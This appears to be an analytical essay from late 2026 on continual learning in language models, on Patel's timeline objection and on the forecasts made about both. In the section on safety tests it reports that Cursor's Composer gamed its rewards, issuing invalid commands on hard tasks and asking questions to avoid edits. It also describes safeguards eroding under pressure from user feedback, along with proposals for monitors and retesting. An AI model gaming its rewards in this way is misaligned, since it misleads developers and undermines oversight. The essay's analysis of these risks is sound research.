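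Cursor extended the method to Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a five-hour cycle that collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor releases the new checkpoint only if it passes a set of tests. In a controlled comparison, edits by the updated model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

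The rewards are so noisy that training needs very large batches, and one editor's forty corrections a week would be too few. Cursor was exploring versions of the method for particular organisations, which would pool feedback from people who share a codebase and its conventions.

Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (May 2026), still described weight changes after release as a subject of research, and memory features as already widely used.

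### Safety tests that describe an earlier model

One reason for this caution, unrelated to chips, is that further learning can invalidate a model's earlier safety tests. Transformer attributed this warning to Yejin Choi, but the transcript of the January 2026 Davos session in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) shows that it came from Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist on the panel. Choi, who was arguing for models that learn in use, said that machine learning courses treat mixing training and testing as "almost a sin". Choi thought the danger was far off and hoped that a model that understood human values well from the start would build all its later learning on that understanding. Bengio asked what would happen if such a model found ways to earn rewards that its designers had not intended.

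Composer had already exploited its rewards on a small scale. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected both behaviors by changing the rewards. It noticed the second behavior because all users shared one model and Cursor was monitoring how often that model edited code.

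Cursor can also test each checkpoint before release, because it produces at most about five a day. A million users with weekly private updates would produce 143,000 a day. Testing each one automatically for ten minutes would take a thousand chips running continuously, and those tests could not replace the weeks that experts spend probing a new model. The researcher Stephanie Chan makes a similar point about alignment training, which also assumes a single static model, in the 2025 conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*

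Engineers and policy researchers have suggested several ways to avoid testing everything. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version and evaluating it again whenever it exceeds the limit. Regulators could also require that the parts of a model responsible for its safety behaviour stay fixed and separate from the parts that learn. Adapters provide some of this separation, but an adapter can still override the behaviour of the frozen weights.

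Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the learning process instead of each updated model. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through months of simulated use, pausing the learning at intervals to measure how each copy had changed. They would then train a monitor on these histories to predict how a real user's copy will change, so that the system can pause or reverse the learning early. The same simulations would serve all users. But the method depends on similar experiences producing similar models, and the researchers acknowledge that small differences may grow until prediction fails. The simulations may also miss rare sequences of inputs that make a model dangerous. The researchers recommend first testing whether such prediction works on today's memory-based systems.

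### What users teach the model

A model's safeguards can weaken without an attack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to discuss a security flaw. Many users who object are professionals with a good reason to ask, so a model rewarded for satisfying users gradually learns to give in when anyone objects. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares the risk to jobs that reward billable hours, where people can become less honest about their time.

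Private weights confine accidental damage to one user's copy, but they also let someone deliberately train away safeguards without other users diluting the effect. A shared model is harder for one person to change, though a coordinated group could change it for everyone. In either case, a developer can filter the training examples, retest refusals after each update, and run a separate filter on the outputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect output filters to still catch plainly harmful text but to miss abilities that a model acquired after the filter was built.

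It is also unclear who would be responsible. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches a specialised tool to discriminate illegally. The developer tested the original model, another company adapted it for insurers, and the agent caused the change without intending or understanding it. Close monitoring of every copy might catch this, but it would mean watching what each user does.

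### Deleting and undoing an update

An editor can delete a document containing a guest's home address from a retrieval system, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a single fact like that from a model's weights. If the model is shared, the address could also appear in an answer to a stranger.

Private adapters make part of this easy, since deleting a user's adapter removes everything it learned. To remove just the address, the company could go back to the last version saved before the model was trained on it and repeat the later updates without it. That requires a record of every update, including the base model, the training data, the settings and the test results. Saving 26 weekly versions takes 2.2 gigabytes as adapters, compared with 416 as full copies. But the company also has to keep all the other private details in the training data so that it can repeat the updates.

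The company needs the same record to undo a mistake. Suppose the assistant misread a correction in week 15 and the editor notices in week 26. Restoring the week-14 version also removes eleven weeks of good corrections, unless the company trains on them again.

An adapter also fits only the base model it was trained on, so when the company replaces that model, it has to rebuild every user's adapter. A file of notes works with the new model on the first day. One LoRA pass over six months of raw text would take about a minute per user, but repeating the SPA training would take 14 hours per user, or 14 million chip-hours for a million users. An adapter generator would be far quicker, but the developer would first have to train a new one for the new model.

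## Whether the proposals answer the timeline objection

Patel's case for longer timelines has three premises:

1. Most valuable work requires learning on the job.
2. Long context windows, notes and retrieval cannot replace that learning.
3. No method in sight will give models this ability soon.

The 2025 proposals bear on whether researchers are close to a method for updating a model's weights after deployment. Some critics think the timeline objection fails even without such a method, because models can do most valuable work without learning on the job, or can learn well enough from the text in their context windows.

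### How much work depends on learning on the job

Nathan Lambert argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI progress is on. Lambert considers existing models to be AGI, and expects continual learning to arrive eventually as a new type of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argued in Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025) that models could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. He imagined a Nobel-winning biologist who can no longer read a textbook or absorb anything new, and argued that ten million such scientists would still make a lot of discoveries.

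The comparison suits research better than it suits most jobs. A new drug is useful everywhere, but much of what an employee knows is useful in only one place. In the December 2025 essay, Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training pipeline for every laboratory's version of every small task. Part of the reason people are worth hiring is that they don't need such a pipeline.

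Programming is the best evidence against Patel here. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that Claude Code users don't complain much that the model lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming has an unusual advantage, because the codebase already records what a newcomer needs to learn. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since the model then learns in its context window what would take a person six months. Both points seem right. Jobs differ in how much of the knowledge they require is written down, and an editor's taste in clips is mostly unwritten.

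The models Patel uses have improved without learning on the job. They scored five out of ten on short language tasks in June 2025, and in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview Patel gave them perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips. The newer models started from a higher level, as one would expect from Lambert's argument. Patel still could not coach them beyond that level, and he still hired people.

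A higher starting level has not been enough for Epoch AI either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for staff on any task. But this doesn't show that the models failed because they couldn't learn on the job. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Months of experience at Epoch AI might or might not correct those faults.

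Ryan Greenblatt had raised this possibility in a reply to Patel's June essay. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). Greenblatt guessed that something other than an inability to learn on the job holds models back on most useful tasks. In software, for example, they did worse than people who had three hours to work, usually because they were poor at acting independently or got confused. Greenblatt thought the inability to learn might well be the limit for Patel's podcasting tasks.

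### How far context and notes can go

Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, thought that Patel had given up on prompting too early. If a few rewritten paragraphs can teach a model Patel's style within a session, a user could save them and load them at the start of every session. When a coding model keeps undoing an optimization, the programmer could explain the optimization in a code comment that the model would see each time. Mowshowitz had not tested whether the comment would work. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this approach to aviation, where engineers succeeded with engines and fixed wings instead of flapping ones.

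Models became much better in 2026 at learning within a session. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by acting. Frontier models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, who also reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are strong evidence that models can learn from experience with fixed weights, but only within one game. The test doesn't require them to remember anything months later.

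Models also need judgement to use saved notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) describes giving two models an irrelevant note about an apple. Claude ignored the note, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. The post argues that newer models use memory more successfully, and predicts that notes and long context will become quite useful as a form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027.

Whether six months of work fits in a context window depends on the job. The transcript assistant reads 780,000 tokens in that time, and several models already have windows of a million tokens or more. Patel's video editor would need about a billion tokens for six months of footage, assuming 40 hours a week and about a million tokens per hour of video, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. At 320 kilobytes per token, Patel's figure for Llama 3 70B, the model's stored results would fill more than 300 terabytes.

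Amodei regards longer context windows as an engineering problem. He said on the Big Technology Podcast that nothing in principle prevents a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Even that window would hold only about three weeks of the footage, so the software would have to choose what to keep. The premise that context cannot replace learning on the job is therefore much weaker for text than it was in June 2025. It is stronger for jobs where experience comes as video, or where nobody has managed to put the skill into words.

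### Opinions on the problem in general

Several prominent researchers have said how close they think a solution is, usually without naming a method. The best-known optimistic remark is Amodei's, from a Big Technology Podcast interview that premiered on 30 July 2025 (Transformer dates it to August). The full sentence is more cautious than the usual quotation. Amodei said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, and would be solved by scale plus a slightly different way of thinking. Amodei didn't say in the interview what the evidence was, but mentioned one possible approach, reinforcement learning in which an agent learns both during an episode (the inner loop) and across episodes (the outer loop).

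Amodei was optimistic mainly because reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, and developers then overcame it with reinforcement learning and by letting models write out their steps. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces a reply to Patel in which Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, made the same comparison, even though he considers longer timelines quite likely. The comparison is limited because reasoning improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, and no software can check whether an editor would have chosen the same clip.

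Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, went further in December 2025, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. His forecast also covered the whole problem, and he did not tie it to any of the published proposals.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was less optimistic in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, titled "AGI is still a decade away". Karpathy counted continual learning among several missing abilities and called the problems tractable but difficult. Transformer also quotes Karpathy as saying the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. That could still take years if each paper needs a new idea.

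Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this problem very fundamental. If so, a better place to store lessons would help only a little. A model might keep all the editor's corrections and still fail to apply them to the next guest.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, doubts that language models have the right kind of learning. In the Amodei interview, Patel paraphrased Sutton as saying, roughly, that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom environments to learn Excel. Amodei answered that those environments are meant to provide breadth, not to cover every skill. GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of text, generalized poorly, and generalization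 began with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence, but calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The cure would use the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units. Sutton and Javed's confidence about forgetting goes well beyond the main published evidence for the algorithm, which concerns loss of plasticity rather than forgetting, in networks far smaller than the trillion-parameter system they want to build.

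Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations against real experience. This would count against methods in which a model writes its own training data. But Active Reading and SPA worked very well for learning facts from documents, because the facts were already in the source text and the model only had to restate them. The criticism is more serious for a model that practises a skill in a world it has imagined.

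Andrew Lampinen, who led the study comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning, argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026) that the field focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Lampinen still considers continual learning very important and thinks people remain better at it than AI.

### Opinions on Hope

Google's Nested Learning paper, which introduced Hope, drew crowds at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, and the publication Transformer collected researchers' reactions to it in January 2026.

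Bing Liu told Transformer that the idea already existed and that the paper was not a breakthrough for continual learning, because it was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu is right that fast and slow weights are a decades-old idea. "A little bit less" understates the results on Manchu and Kalamang, but that test involved only two tasks in sequence. Liu's larger complaint, that people still package the training data, also applies to it. Liu also warned that a model with several learning systems becomes hard to control because it is difficult to tell which system caused a mistake.

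Chris Paxton, who works on robotics and AI, objected to Hope's small scale. It had 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and he thought it still seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". His figures cover only the versions trained from scratch. They leave out the converted Llama models, which had up to 8 billion weights and produced some of the best continual learning results. But nobody tested those models on a job either, so his judgement still seems fair.

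Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, was also cautious. When an angel investor asked how far the results went towards continual learning, Behrouz said the question was really hard and that what the paper explained might be enough, "but I doubt that".

### Is a method in sight?

In June 2025, Patel saw no obvious way to build learning on the job into language models. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he saw several. He no longer thought architecture was the main bottleneck, because researchers already had many working ideas for compressing what a model reads. Perhaps the harder question was what objective to use when training the weights after a session.

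Patel favoured on-policy self-distillation, which Shenfeld and colleagues tested with expert demonstrations. In Patel's version, the teacher has a whole session of work in its context instead of an expert's answer. This doesn't require anyone to write a reward, and it avoids training the model to reproduce the session's transcript.

Patel points out a weakness in this method, which is that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its answer follows from that mistake, so the teacher grades steps the teacher itself would never have taken. Trajectory-Refined Distillation, which Patel mentions, has the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onward.

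These methods make it hard to argue that no workable approach is in sight. Sparse memory fine-tuning retained a thousand updates with modest forgetting, and self-distillation taught a model facts that it could use to answer indirect questions. But the thousand updates were all trivia facts, and the self-distilled model learned only three skills in sequence, from clean expert answers. No published experiment seems to have combined both methods' strengths and followed one person's corrections for six months.

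Greenblatt suspected in 2025 that Patel's particular tasks needed no new method. In a reply quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Greenblatt wrote that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle them and that an AI could run the training itself, but companies hadn't turned this into an easy product. Later results support part of this, since a small adapter has ample room for one editor's preferences. But they also suggest that simple fine-tuning on a few corrections would teach their wording better than the reasons behind them.

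### Learning from very little data

Patel's remaining doubt is about data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, 50,000 to more than a million times as many. Patel also argues that an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but that a trained model still needs huge numbers of examples for each new skill.

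Bigger models learn more from each token, but according to the usual scaling law, size alone cannot close the gap. The Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, approximates a model's loss as

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a developer splits the computing budget optimally between N and D, the term with N is about 0.82 times the term with D. An infinitely large model would reduce the N term to zero. The D term could then grow to 1.82 times its original size without raising the total loss, so D could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10, a tiny factor compared with the gap between models and people.

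The law describes pretraining from scratch, so it doesn't directly predict how many corrections a finished model needs. Context distillation also avoids part of the problem, because a program can generate many training texts from one correction. The editor supplies very little data, and the developer uses more computing to make up for the inefficiency.

The student model can still learn only what the teacher learned from its context, so the dispute over context windows matters for weight updates too. As models get better at learning in context, there will be more to distil, but users will need weight updates less often.

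Patel's more speculative idea is for a model to practise in simulations it builds itself, which the Dwarkesh Podcast essay calls dreaming. The precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing program. Given two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice, but it played dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. A language model could similarly use a lot of computing to rehearse one user's work. For an editing assistant, the simulation would have to include the editor's taste, which is what the assistant is meant to learn.

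### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues published a method that uses no gradient steps. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, they let an open model with 27 billion weights run itself and gave it access to its weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model looked for an internal direction that separated finished answers from those cut off when it ran out of tokens, then weakened that direction in its weights. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct answers. A second, independent editing session also produced a significant improvement.

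Downes (2026) writes in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a short commentary on the paper, that people may one day cite the paper as a major turning point. Downes also describes a test in which the model had to repair a broken version it was given, and notes that larger models did better at self-repair.

A model's ability to diagnose its own fault and find the weights responsible is impressive, but the edit in the mathematics experiment fixed a tendency to hit the length limit and did not need to add new knowledge. The edit also relied on graded answers. The same approach might help an assistant that always writes too much, but there is no obvious internal direction to weaken when the model must learn that a guest's company has changed its name.

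### Gradual progress and lessons from many copies

In a December 2025 essay, Patel predicted gradual progress on continual learning rather than a single moment when somebody solves it. Patel compared it to in-context learning, which developers were still improving five years after GPT-3. Patel expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Patel also expected models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

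The essay also describes what could happen once models learn on the job. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had suggested to Patel that specialized agents might do their work and then send what they learned to a central model, which would distil it in batches. Because of this prospect, Patel still expected enormous effects later, though he was pessimistic about the next few years.

Patel expects diminishing returns from adding copies. Suppose a useful lesson comes up in one of every thousand consulting jobs. If a thousand agents each do one job, there is a 63% chance that at least one encounters it, and with ten thousand agents it is almost certain. After that, more agents help only with rarer lessons. Patel also doubts that the first laboratory to make continual learning work would keep its lead, because competitors would see how the feature worked and copy it.

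The 2025 proposals provide few of the parts such a system would need. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined two cartridges trained on different companies' reports, and Cursor pools feedback from all its users, who want roughly the same thing from the model. Neither is close to merging thousands of agents that have learned different and sometimes contradictory lessons. The system would also have to keep an editor's private rules out of the shared model.

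A commenter on the essay argued that pooled experience could make up for slow learning. A company's AI agents might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a job, but tens of thousands of copies collecting data together could still learn it sooner. The commenter conceded that this would not work for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The same limit applies to learning one editor's preferences.

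### Where the forecasts stand in December 2026

| Forecast | Made | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas: continual learning solved satisfactorily in 2026 | December 2025 | Less than a month left, with no public product that fits |
| Patel: laboratories release something they call continual learning in 2026 | December 2025 | Cursor's frequent updates come close, under the name "real-time RL" |
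| Amodei: a "good chance" of solving it within a year or two | February 2026 | Open until February 2028 |
| Patel: models improve mainly through use after release by the end of 2027 | June 2026 | Open |
| Kokotajlo: even odds by the end of 2028 of learning on the job as people do | June 2025 | Open |

Douglas's forecast looks likely to fail, at least among publicly released systems, though laboratories may have better ones that they have not released. Cursor updates Composer several times a day, but every user gets the same weights. Engram, which Jessy Lin co-founded, comes nearer to Patel's idea of an employee. Sequoia Capital says Engram aims to build a model that knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. That description does not show that Engram has succeeded, and a model for a team still differs from one that learns from each user.

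Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, describes a more gradual path that fits these products fairly well. In his reply quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, developers add a fine-tuning run every week and eventually every day, with more and more data from real work. In the scenario, this clumsy method arrives in early 2027 and a more elegant one replaces it later that year. Cursor was already using the clumsy method for programming in March 2026.

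Patel's scenario for the end of 2027 requires a larger advance. An AI would work alongside a person for a full week, the person would give it a thumbs up or down, and after a thumbs up the base model would distil what the AI had learned. A single rating gives very little information about which of the week's decisions were good, so the model would have to learn mostly from its own understanding of the session. The lessons would also reach every other user, so any mistake or private detail in them would do more harm.

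### Automated research as a way around the objection

The largest change in forecasts during 2026 came from the speed of AI research, not from any of these proposals. In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build it. The commenter replied that these researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning was 5 to 15 years away at the normal pace, faster research might cut that to 1 to 3 years.

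By November 2026, Patel had reached much the same view. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field will follow by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Patel cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

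If that forecast is right, the claim that no method will arrive soon is probably wrong, even if none of the 2025 proposals is that method. Patel still holds the rest of the argument. In a discussion on 24 November, Patel said it was totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, and that missing learning abilities reduce what models can produce.

Other forecasters have revised their estimates for similar reasons. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt nearly doubled the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. A major reason was faster progress on large software tasks. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that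 leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, puts the chance at about 20% and has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether success on clean tasks carries over to messy ones. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such questions, calls the nature of the gap between the two one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Some experiments try to measure this gap by having AIs manage a real café and a real shop, where they have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

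The Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that models improve quickly only where results are easy to check and the task is easy to repeat many times. A thousand agents can work on copies of the same software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Research on continual learning includes both kinds of task. An automated researcher could run the trivia and translation experiments thousands of times with different update rules, but it could not so easily repeat six months with a human editor. It might therefore find methods that do very well on the existing benchmarks long before anyone knows whether they work in a job.
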